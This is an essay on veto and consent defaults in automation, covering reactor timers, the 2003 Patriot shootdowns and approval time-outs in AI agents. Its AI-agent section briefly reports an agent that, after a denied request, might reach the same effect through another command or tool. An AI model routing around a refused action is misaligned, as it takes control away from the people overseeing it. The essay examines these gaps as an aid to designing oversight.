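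The participants were four working air traffic controllers averaging almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot. They gathered around a picture of a future radar screen showing two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft's radio and altitude-reporting equipment had failed just after it reported starting to climb. Nobody could tell how high it was, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

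The group considered one intervention after another:

- Taking control of all the incoming aircraft would have been safe in principle, but one participant expected "a mad scramble", and it would have used far more airspace than necessary.
- Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages while they were dealing with the emergency.
- Taking control of only the leading aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which might have pushed aircraft closer together.
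- Warning the other pilots would have achieved little, because the controllers did not know what the silent aircraft was going to do.

They agreed on none of these. One controller finally asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Early on, controllers do not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so to intervene they would have to restrict many of them on little evidence. The restrictions would reduce traffic flow, add to the controllers' workload and meet resistance from pilots who could see no reason for them. If the controllers wait, they learn which few aircraft are affected, but they must then hurry to give those aircraft detailed instructions after the situation has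 already deteriorated.

A longer veto window gives the crew more time to check the controller's diagnosis but leaves less time to recover if it is wrong. Suppose the cabin will reach a dangerous pressure in 60 seconds, and the controller attributes the leak to the wrong valve. If the crew objects after 28 seconds, it has 32 seconds to find the real leak and stop it. If it uses all of a 50-second window, it may be surer that the diagnosis is wrong, but it has only 10 seconds left. The window must therefore be short enough to leave time for recovery after a veto as well as for the automatic action.

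Announcing the action earlier does not necessarily solve this. Dekker and Woods argue that alarms triggered by a fixed threshold usually come either too early or too late. If the life-support controller announces a leak at the first slight fall in pressure, the crew has more time, but the gauges may not yet differ enough to show whether the diagnosis is right. An earlier announcement therefore raises *H* but may also raise *V*.

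Their remedy is for the automation to show continuously how much it is doing to keep conditions normal. A display might show that the oxygen supply has been rising for several minutes to hold the cabin pressure steady. The crew could then look into the cause before any countdown began, leaving much less to verify within the window. Steelworks in the 1970s lacked this kind of display. Supervisors of newly automated plants could see little of what the automation was doing and were unsure how their intervention would interfere with it, so they often let problems escalate.

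The experiment is better evidence that the dilemma exists than of how often people handle it badly. It tested one small group using still pictures and no firm time limit, and the participants had only just learned the rules. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents in the same research, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, involved the same trade-offs. They also say that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma. They may be right about the underlying conflict, but the experiment did not test trained users of the new system, who might have handled the dilemma much better.

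They add that controllers tend to intervene earlier after a close call. Intervening early removes the evidence of whether there would have been a problem, so controllers may drift back towards waiting until the next close call. Automatic actions can hide evidence in the same way. If the valve closes and the pressure recovers, the crew may never find out whether it would have recovered anyway.

### The depressurisation timer in boiling-water reactors

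Operators of boiling-water reactors have nearly two minutes to veto the automatic depressurisation system (ADS). In these reactors, water boils around the nuclear fuel inside a pressure vessel. If the water level falls and the high-pressure pumps cannot restore it, the ADS opens valves to let out steam. This lowers the pressure so that other pumps, which deliver far more water but only at low pressure, can refill the vessel.

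The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains its staff on the system with the NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual, Chapter 10.2, Automatic Depressurization System* (2011). In the version described there, the valves open automatically when four conditions hold:

1. The water has fallen to Level 1, a mark low enough to suggest a threat to the fuel.
2. A separate signal confirms that the water is also below Level 3, a higher mark. This prevents one faulty level instrument from setting off the system.
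3. At least one low-pressure pump is running, so that there is water to replace what the vessel loses as steam.
4. A timer has run for 105 seconds.

The system then opens seven of the reactor's 11 safety relief valves, which discharge the steam into a large pool of water. Designs differ between plants. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes typical designs in which the system also checks for high pressure in the drywell, the chamber around the vessel, because high pressure there suggests a broken pipe.

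The delay gives the high-pressure pumps time to restore the water level, and it gives the operator time to judge whether they are succeeding. A needless depressurisation cools the vessel very quickly, and the NRC counts it among the most severe transients a vessel can undergo. If the reactor has failed to shut down when it should, depressurisation also makes its power harder to control, because the core becomes more reactive as it cools. Some emergency procedures therefore require operators to prevent it.

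Operators have more choices than a single veto button would give them.

| What the operator does | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The valves open after 105 seconds if the other conditions still hold |
| Presses both reset buttons | The timer returns to zero and starts another 105 seconds |
| Turns both inhibit switches | The system will not act automatically until an operator switches it back on |
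| Arms and presses the manual buttons | The valves open without delay if a low-pressure pump is running |

The buttons and switches come in pairs because the system has two independent divisions, and either can open the valves. Resetting only one division does not stop the other. The timer also resets itself if the water level recovers. After inhibiting the system, the operator can still open the valves by hand.

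### How engineers set the reactor's limits

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC wanted reactors to rely less on operators to start depressurisation by hand. Where the automatic system required high drywell pressure, it might not act if the vessel lost water without raising that pressure. *Evaluation of NUREG-0737 Item II.K.3.18* (1982), by the BWR Owners' Group, an association of utilities with boiling-water reactors, compared eight designs, including the existing one. The existing timer was typically set to 120 seconds, the maximum.

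One proposal added a second timer, which would start when the water reached Level 1 and run for about eight minutes. If the water was still low after that, the system would stop requiring high drywell pressure and start the usual two-minute countdown. The valves would then open about ten minutes after the water reached Level 1.

The engineers derived the eight minutes from two limits like those in the inequality. The timer had to be short enough to keep the fuel's metal cladding from overheating. Earlier analyses had shown adequate cooling when depressurisation came ten minutes after Level 1, provided no pipe had broken inside the drywell. The timer also had to be long enough for the high-pressure pumps to restore the water level in a reactor that had failed to shut down, where depressurisation would make matters worse. The BWR Owners' Group treated eight minutes as preliminary and said an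 exact setting would need detailed analysis. The typical designs that the NRC describes now include a bypass timer of this kind.

A window sometimes has to leave time for a milder remedy to work, as well as for a person to check the diagnosis. Here, the lower limit was set by how long the pumps needed to raise the water level, rather than by how long the operator needed to respond. In some older plants, the backup cooling equipment could keep the fuel covered but could not raise the water above the trigger level within two minutes. If the designers had simply dropped the drywell condition, the system would have depressurised those reactors unnecessarily unless an operator stopped it.

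The reactor operator's check is also easier than the one in the valve example. The operator mainly has to see whether the water level is recovering, which an instrument shows, and the procedures specify in advance some cases in which to inhibit the system. The second level signal does part of the verification automatically. However, the NRC's reasons for the delay explain what operators are meant to do in 105 seconds and do not show that they can always do it.

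A reset button would suit the life-support controller if the leak were slow. A crew still comparing gauges could ask for another 20 seconds without rejecting the diagnosis. The designer would have to cap the number of resets, since each one brings the action closer to the upper limit. For an undecided operator who may be called away, resetting is safer than inhibiting the system, because the automatic protection returns when the timer runs out. If the operator inhibits the system and then becomes absorbed in another problem, the protection stays off until someone remembers to restore it.

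## What should happen when nobody answers

Even a carefully chosen veto window sometimes runs out before anyone answers. The designer must decide beforehand whether the valve then closes or stays open. The better choice depends on how often each design leads to each kind of mistake and how serious those mistakes are.

### Comparing the expected losses

Let *q* be the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. Let *Ld* be the loss from an untreated fault and *Lw* the loss from a wrong recovery, such as closing a sound valve while the real fault continues. If the crew stops a wrong recovery, the real fault remains untreated, so the loss is *Ld*. A correct recovery results in no loss. Four more probabilities describe what happens to the proposals.

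| | Under veto | Under consent |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong proposal takes effect | *m* | *a* |
| A right proposal does not take effect in time | *v* | *u* |

The expected loss per proposal is then:

- Veto: (1 − *q*)*v*·*Ld* + *q*[*m*·*Lw* + (1 − *m*)*Ld*]
- Consent: (1 − *q*)*u*·*Ld* + *q*[*a*·*Lw* + (1 − *a*)*Ld*]

Subtracting the first from the second shows that veto is better when

(1 − *q*)(*u* − *v*)*Ld* > *q*(*m* − *a*)(*Lw* − *Ld*).

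The left side is the harm from not carrying out correct recoveries under consent that would have gone ahead under veto. The right side is the extra harm from wrong recoveries that go ahead under veto but would have been stopped under consent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *q* = 0.02, *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4, *u* = 0.10 and *v* = 0.01. Of 10,000 proposals, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right.

| | Under veto | Under consent |
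|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 100 | 80 |
| Right proposals that do not take effect | 98 | 980 |

Veto causes 20 more wrong recoveries, but missing or mistaken answers leave 882 fewer faults untreated. That is about 44 more faults treated for each extra wrong recovery. Stopping a wrong recovery would still have left a fault untreated, so veto is better unless a wrong recovery is more than about 45 times as harmful as an untreated fault.

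This limit is sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change to the example | Veto is better until a wrong recovery costs |
|---|---|
| None | 45 times an untreated fault |
| The diagnosis is wrong in 10% of cases, not 2% | 9 times |
| Consent lets through 10% of wrong proposals, not 40% | 12 times |
| Consent fails to carry out 3% of right proposals, not 10% | 11 times |

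If people answer equally often and judge equally well under both designs, the comparison is simpler because only the unanswered proposals matter. Let *s* be the chance that an unanswered diagnosis is wrong. The average loss is *s*·*Lw* if the system acts on the diagnosis and *Ld* if it leaves the fault alone, so it should act if *Lw* is less than *Ld*/*s*.

A designer who uses the controller's overall error rate for *s* may get the wrong answer. Suppose the controller is wrong 2% of the time, and the crew leaves 5% of right proposals and 50% of wrong ones unanswered. About 17% of the unanswered proposals are then wrong, so acting on them is better only if a wrong recovery does less than about six times the harm of an untreated fault.

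### What the comparison leaves out

An average loss counts one wrong recovery as equal to 45 untreated faults, even if the faults are minor and the wrong recovery kills the crew. It also leaves out whether anyone can undo the result. A crew can reopen a valve, and a controller could reopen it automatically if closing it did not stop the pressure from falling. Reopening the valve would make *Lw* smaller and might make acting the better choice.

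Waiting can be reversible too. If the leak is slow, an action approved ten minutes late may still fix it, and *Ld* should then include only the loss from the delay. New readings may also correct the diagnosis in the meantime.

In the example, 1% of all proposals end in a wrong recovery under veto and 0.8% under consent. Over 100 independent proposals, the chance of at least one wrong recovery is 63% under veto and 55% under consent. If a single wrong recovery would kill the crew, neither design is acceptable, and the designer has to improve the diagnosis or choose a less dangerous recovery.

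The formula also treats the operators' behaviour as fixed, but people adapt to the automation. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, describe a driving-simulator experiment with 20 students. The students used cruise control to follow another car and had to brake themselves when that car slowed sharply. In the third trial, before they had alerts, they took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake. By the end of seven trials with correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When the alert failed to sound in the next trial, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had alerts.

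For half of the students, the alert also failed in the following trial. They braked after 1.73 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds at the first failure, so the first failure had made them more watchful. But the students' trust recovered quickly once the alerts worked again. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that designers should not rely on drivers to stay vigilant after a failure, and that cars need a technical backup.

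They considered two backups for a driver who does not brake. In one, the car sounds an alert, then brakes hard if the driver has not responded within two seconds. In the other, it brakes as it sounds the alert. The two-second wait can let the car get closer to the one in front. If both cars start at the same speed and the front car brakes at 0.4 *g* while the rear car brakes at 0.2 *g*, the gap shrinks by about four metres in those two seconds, and the rear car is still closing at about four metres per second. In slow, dense traffic, four metres may be most of the gap.

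### Whether a person must have the last word

A supporter of consent might reject the whole calculation because it allows a machine to decide if the numbers favour it. Inagaki quotes a principle from David Woods (1989) and Charles Billings (1997): "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". One way to set out the argument for it is:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so automation will sometimes act on a false picture of events.
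2. A person who is present can often recognise that the picture is false.
3. That person can use this judgement only if the automation cannot overrule it.
4. The person must therefore have final authority.

Inagaki accepts the first premise, which is his own explanation for why people remain in automated systems. The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya supports the third. During the approach, the pilot unintentionally commanded a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. He then tried to continue the landing without correctly cancelling that mode. The automation counteracted his push on the controls as a disturbance, and the aircraft stalled. The pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in, but the automation did not carry out his intention to land.

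The second premise is less secure, because a person on the spot does not always have the better picture. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS, the collision avoidance system, collided over southern Germany. One crew had a TCAS instruction to descend and the other had one to climb, but both descended. Pilots are allowed to disregard a TCAS instruction that is definitely wrong, but the system coordinates its instructions between the two aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite may steer into the other's path.

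The conclusion is also ambiguous, because final authority could mean that nothing happens without a person's decision, which requires consent, or that a person can always prevent an action. A veto design also satisfies the second meaning if the person has enough time and is able to respond. The principle rules out level 6.5, which gives no chance to object, but it does not by itself settle whether consent is required or a veto is enough.

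A weakness of requiring consent is that operators can approve from habit, which also defeats the purpose of the principle. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

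Inagaki responds to the principle by arguing that waiting for a person also has consequences. The pilots at Cali had full authority over their speed brakes, which stayed out as they tried to climb away from a mountain. He argues that automation may act without an order at such a moment if the operator has approved these life-saving actions in advance. Authority can then move between person and computer as the situation changes, which he calls situation-adaptive autonomy.

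Advance approval partly answers the objection, because a person has still made a decision, and made it calmly. It works well for the speed brakes because hardly any pilot would want them together with full thrust, and the computer can detect that combination without diagnosing anything.

Advance approval works less well for the valve. The crew has agreed only to the closing of leaking valves, and the controller may not be able to tell a leaking valve from a sound one. The crew should therefore approve an action for specified sensor readings rather than for a diagnosis. For example, it might allow automatic closure only when the flow meter and a second pressure sensor both indicate a leak. If they disagreed, the controller would have to request approval.

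### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should have authority, and that this requires mathematical models, simulations and experiments. He had already built a mathematical model of the question for an engine failure during take-off.

The standard rule depends on V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin braking and still stop on the runway. The pilot should reject the take-off if an engine fails below V1 and continue if it fails at V1 or above. But the pilot may have only seconds to work out whether the engine has really failed. Every year there are reports of pilots who wrongly rejected a take-off and ran off the end of the runway.

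In that model, published in 2000, Inagaki analysed the risks and proved that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The following example uses invented speeds, with V1 at 140 knots and an aircraft that gains 4 knots per second.

| Speed when the warning appears | Time left before V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 80 knots | 15 seconds | The pilot |
| 120 knots | 5 seconds | Depends on the situation |
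| 136 knots | 1 second | The computer, if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed |

At 80 knots, the pilot can look at the instruments and still stop comfortably, but at 136 knots a second of hesitation uses up the last chance to stop safely. The aircraft keeps accelerating while the pilot thinks, so doing nothing means continuing the take-off. Deciding to stop after that point is the most dangerous choice.

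The proof shows that neither extreme is best within the model. The point at which authority should pass from the pilot to the computer depends on the model's probabilities and losses, and Inagaki gives no single answer for the middle range.

Designers can also help without moving authority. In his 2003 chapter, Inagaki describes aircraft that delay the engine fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilot keeps full control but does not hear an alarm that might prompt a late attempt to stop. He also concluded from his take-off model that conventional warning systems do not effectively reduce accidents from rejected take-offs, and that pilots need a new kind of interface.

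A life-support controller could change its default in a similar way. It might wait for approval if the pressure is falling slowly and act after a veto window if it is falling fast. The rate of fall is a good basis for the switch because the controller can measure it without knowing the cause. A fast fall makes waiting more dangerous, but it does not make the diagnosis "valve leak" more likely to be right.

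### Trust after the computer acts without permission

People may not accept a computer that sometimes takes over. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) analysed how far participants trusted a system that could change its own level of automation and make decisions when time was short. Trust was higher when the system was more reliable, and fell when it made a mistake. Trust also fell when participants disagreed with the system, even if it was right.

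Itoh and colleagues separately studied safety actions that the automation carried out without allowing anyone to intervene. These actions did not reduce trust when the automation was always right, but participants tended to lower their ratings when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. The second result is the one that applies to fault management, because no diagnostic system for a complex plant is always right.

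Ratings of trust matter because a crew that distrusts the controller may start to veto correct actions, though they do not show whether people would have been safer with the final say. Itoh and colleagues suggest that operators will accept such automation more readily if they understand the situation. If the valve closes after an unanswered countdown, the screen should therefore show the readings behind the decision, so that a crew that was still undecided can see whether the action was right.

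### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It has a consent mode and a veto mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator halts the engagement. The Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes the same two modes and states that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision.

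During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Published findings leave some doubt about how each launch happened.

| | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar | Ballistic missile |
| Firing mode | Official accident summary gives none | Automatic, according to Hawley |
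| Last human step before launch | The crew launched the missile | The command centre ordered launchers to "ready" |
| What would have prevented the launch | Holding fire | Leaving the launchers on standby, or halting the engagement |

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

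The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

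The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

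In the British summary, "autonomous operation" refers to the battery's communications, not to the computer firing by itself. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described the Patriot operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic" but did not say which engagements ran in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence attributes the launch to the crew, so the Tornado case is better evidence about people who accept a wrong classification than about a missed veto.

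### One order with two meanings

The F/A-18 shootdown is closer to a missed veto. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery designated it as a missile too. These reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

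Hawley says instead that the system reported a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and homed in on the F/A-18. On either account, three groups of operators agreed on something false. Their agreement would have been strong evidence only if each group had reached its conclusion independently.

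Hawley also writes that after the Tornado was lost, the commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, they had added an approval step to a veto design. When the false missile appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired.

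The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes the Central Command summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. Hawley is a well-placed witness because he led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, but he is the only source for the claim about the automatic mode.

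If Hawley is right, the director was mistaken about the default. He thought a launch would require another decision, but the missile would fire unless somebody stopped it. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The display should have shown which default applied, as the rules for automatic lane changes require. A message such as "Ready: will fire automatically" would have shown the director what his order meant.

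Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was one more chance to intervene. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. According to the pilot's father, quoted in the copied NBC report, the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch. Few people could discover in that time that a classification was wrong when two batteries and a command centre had just agreed on it.

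### Different defaults for different targets

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system from the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A missed warhead would have been catastrophic and there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake, so firing by default made sense. Patriot follows the same logic but operates at lower altitudes, where air traffic is denser and harder to identify. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

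US Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. The system was right about nine of the ten targets it classified as ballistic missiles, and wrong about the only one it classified as an anti-radiation missile. These counts leave out any proposals that operators rejected, and a single case cannot establish an error rate, so they only illustrate how to compare error rates between classifications.

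If one in ten unanswered ballistic-missile classifications were wrong, firing by default would be better as long as hitting a friendly aircraft was less than ten times as bad as letting a missile through. A missile that reached a crowded camp could kill far more people than a fighter carries, so firing is the better default. Hawley, who is generally sceptical of automatic operation, agrees that ballistic-missile engagements are too fast and complex for the semi-automatic mode.

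The case for firing by default at supposed anti-radiation missiles is much weaker. Such a missile threatens mainly the radar and its crew, the criteria did not match the Iraqi threat, and a short delay would probably have allowed the error over Kuwait to be corrected. The same battery might reasonably require consent before firing at these missiles and use a veto for the other kind of target. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is largely all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

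The Army had changed Patriot's default before. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that when the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, computers directed the batteries' responses and soldiers had no part in deciding whether to fire. Signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars produced false targets. Patriot units later switched to a manual mode in which operators made that decision. According to Hawley, the Army was nevertheless too confident in automatic operation after the war.

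After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could engage only with specific permission, which Hawley says often takes too long to obtain against a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the war provided no evidence of the harm that default might have caused.

Requiring a human decision does not by itself prevent such losses. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* misidentified two F/A-18s as threats and shot one down. Task & Purpose reports that Navy investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". As with the Tornado, holding fire would have saved the aircraft.

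## Approval time-outs in AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and other software carries them out, such as editing files or restarting a server. Many agents ask a person for approval before they change anything important. That person may be asleep, so the people who build agents also have to choose what the agent does by default if no one responds.

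Suppose an online shop stops taking orders at 03:00. An agent reads the server logs, finds that the database has no free connections, attributes this to a memory leak and proposes to restart the database. The proposal then goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "restart" and "orders database".
2. The software around the model checks the request against a set of rules, which may allow it, forbid it or call for a person's approval.
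3. If the rules call for approval, the software holds the command and shows the request to a person.
4. If the person approves, the software runs the command and passes the result to the model. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal and writes its next step.

The surrounding software runs the restart, so its programmers decide what happens when nobody answers at step 3.

### One restart under three defaults

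In this example, the engineer on call does not see the request until 07:00. In a veto design, the software goes ahead after a set time, while in a consent design it keeps waiting or treats the request as refused. The diagnosis may also be wrong. If a faulty overnight job has taken all the connections, a restart cuts off payments in progress, and the job takes the connections again as soon as the database is back.

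| If nobody answers | Memory leak (diagnosis right) | Faulty job (diagnosis wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after five minutes | Shop recovers soon after 03:05 | Payments fail and the shop stays down |
| Keep waiting | Shop is down until the engineer approves at 07:00 | Shop is down, and the engineer may still approve the restart |
| Refuse after five minutes | Shop is down until someone makes a new request | Shop is down, but the old request can do no harm |

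Whether the agent should go ahead depends on the expected losses, as it did for the valve. Waiting and refusing have the same effect at 03:05, but by 07:00 a waiting request is four hours old, and the engineer may approve a restart for a database that has since recovered. After a refusal, the agent has to ask again and can base the new request on new readings.

Refusing also carries a risk, because the model keeps working. An older guide for programmers who use Anthropic's model Claude, in an unofficial copy on jaan.to, warned that Claude would treat a request as denied after 60 seconds and "try a different approach". For the shop, that might mean harmlessly checking which jobs are running, or it might mean killing the database process, which amounts to a restart. Microsoft reports that it recently closed a similar gap in its own agent, where an action blocked through one tool was still possible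 through another. A refusal therefore has to cover the effect as well as the particular command.

### What three current agents do

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent diagnoses and repairs faults in services on the company's Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a fix and shows the buttons "Approve" and "Deny". In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports afterwards. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The agent has no mode at level 6, the veto. Microsoft gives no time limit for an answer in Review mode.

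Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives an example in which an agent responds to an alert at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that a service is using 94% of its memory, recalls that a restart fixed a similar problem before, and proposes another. Microsoft introduces this as work the agent does "while you sleep", but in Review mode the restart doesn't happen until someone clicks to approve it.

The choice of mode is easy to get wrong. A new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. In an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, incident plans started in Review, so an administrator who learned the old default may expect an approval request that never comes. The label "ask", which an administrator can give a tool, can also be misleading. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*,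 the agent pauses for approval before using such a tool in Review mode but approves the action automatically in Autonomous mode.

When a request needs approval, Anthropic's software kit for building agents on Claude calls a function that the programmer has written and waits for it to return. If a person may take longer to respond than the program can reasonably stay running, the programmer can defer the request, so that the program exits with the request still pending and resumes later from its saved session.

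Devin, a coding agent, comes closest to a veto window. According to its developer, Cognition, Devin by default shows its plan, waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds. However, Cognition's *Devin 2.1* says that Devin waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead, and that Cognition intends to retire the setting that controls this. Because these accounts conflict, Devin's current behaviour is uncertain. Waiting only when the model is unsure would not protect against a confident but wrong diagnosis.

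| Agent | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Keeps waiting |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | Acts without asking |
| Agents built with Anthropic's kit | Keep waiting, or save the request and resume later |
| Devin | Proceeds with its plan after thirty seconds, or waits only if unsure |

So none of the three gives a person a true veto window before each action. Devin's thirty-second window covers a whole plan, and it may be impossible to judge the effects of some steps until earlier ones have finished.

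### Requests that expire

Recent security proposals tend to favour refusal. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents, recommends refusing an action when a request for human approval times out. It requires refusal when an action paused to collect more context reaches its time limit. Any step that depends on a paused action must pause too, while unrelated steps should continue. In the shop, the agent could keep collecting logs but could not reopen the checkout on the assumption that the restart had worked.

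In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), each held request ends as approved, rejected or expired. An approval that arrives after the deadline has no effect, and a timely one releases exactly the request the person reviewed. Recording "expired" separately from "rejected" is useful because an engineer who slept through a request has not disagreed with it. So far, the released software has been shown only to hold a request.

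Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that in the data company's agent kit, a request that needs permission fails if the programmer has not supplied a function to answer it.

### Checking again before acting

Binding an approval to the exact request stops an agent from changing the command after review, but it does not detect that the server has changed. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a gate between the agent and its tools that takes both into account. The gate works out a decision from the proposed action *A*, the policy *P* and the current state of the system *S*:

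(*A*, *P*, *S*) → permit, defer or deny.

The gate always gives the same decision for the same inputs. At 03:00, the policy requires a person's approval for restarting a production database, so the gate defers the restart. The deferral ends when a person answers, the time-out expires or new information arrives. Each of these events changes the state and leads the gate to evaluate the restart again, rather than running it directly. If the engineer approves at 07:00 but the database has recovered, a suitable policy can still deny the restart. Permits can also expire, so the gate must re-evaluate an approved restart that waits too long in a queue.

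Fatmi reasons that agents produce proposals faster than people can review them, and that existing software tends to proceed when a check fails. The gate therefore never treats a missing answer as permission.

The action stays on hold until somebody answers. In Fatmi's tests, the gate took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach a decision, while the engineer in the example took four hours. Passing the request to someone else may shorten the wait. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* describes business software that sends a request to a designated approver if the user in the conversation does not respond in time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that can hold an action until a check on the target has finished, rather than until a person responds. If the deadline passes first, the system evaluates the action again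 and often pauses it or refers it to a person. The designer still needs to set a default for when the last approver on the list does not respond.

A second evaluation also cannot catch a wrong diagnosis unless the policy includes a relevant check. If the policy allowed a restart only when no single job held most of the connections, the gate would block the mistaken restart. Without such a rule, a restart based on the wrong diagnosis of a memory leak would pass the second evaluation as easily as the first. Fatmi's design explicitly does not address whether the agent's intention is correct.

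### No execution without a judgement

Liu (2026), in *LERA*, argues that execution should be structurally impossible until a judgement has taken place. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Optimisation finds a better way to do something, and execution does it. Neither settles whether the system should act at all.
2. Settling that is the job of judgement, which most systems add from outside as an approval, a review or an emergency stop.
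3. People can skip an outside step, delay it or fill in the record afterwards, and the system can still act.
4. Judgement must therefore be part of the only path to execution, as a circuit breaker is part of a circuit.

Liu calls this a change from "Default-Execute" to "Default-Block". In the shop, the restart command could not reach the database until the judgement was complete, however long that took and however confident the model was.

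The third step is too sweeping, because an ordinary approval step can do what Liu wants if the software enforces it. For example, Azure SRE Agent in Review mode already holds changes to Azure infrastructure until somebody approves them. The criticism fits Autonomous mode better, where an action covered by a rule marked "ask" goes ahead without approval.

A required judgement can also become routine. Pilots and AutoCAMS participants approved wrong proposals without adequate checking, and an engineer who approves every restart without reading the request would close Liu's circuit breaker each time. Liu deliberately leaves the quality of the judgement aside, and the architecture is meant to ensure that the judgement has authority whether or not it is correct.

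Microsoft accepts that requiring approval for everything leaves a person "operating the system one click at a time". It advises teams to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they always approve to Autonomous mode. This advice assumes that consistent approval means the diagnoses were right, but it could equally mean that nobody was checking. Even careful reviewers may see too few cases to find an error. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong and ten incidents occur during the trial, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten diagnoses are right.

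### Reversible actions approved in advance

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope" before an emergency, a set of actions that the machine may take at speed. Each action must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate. Actions inside the envelope run immediately, and people audit a sample afterwards. The machine may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

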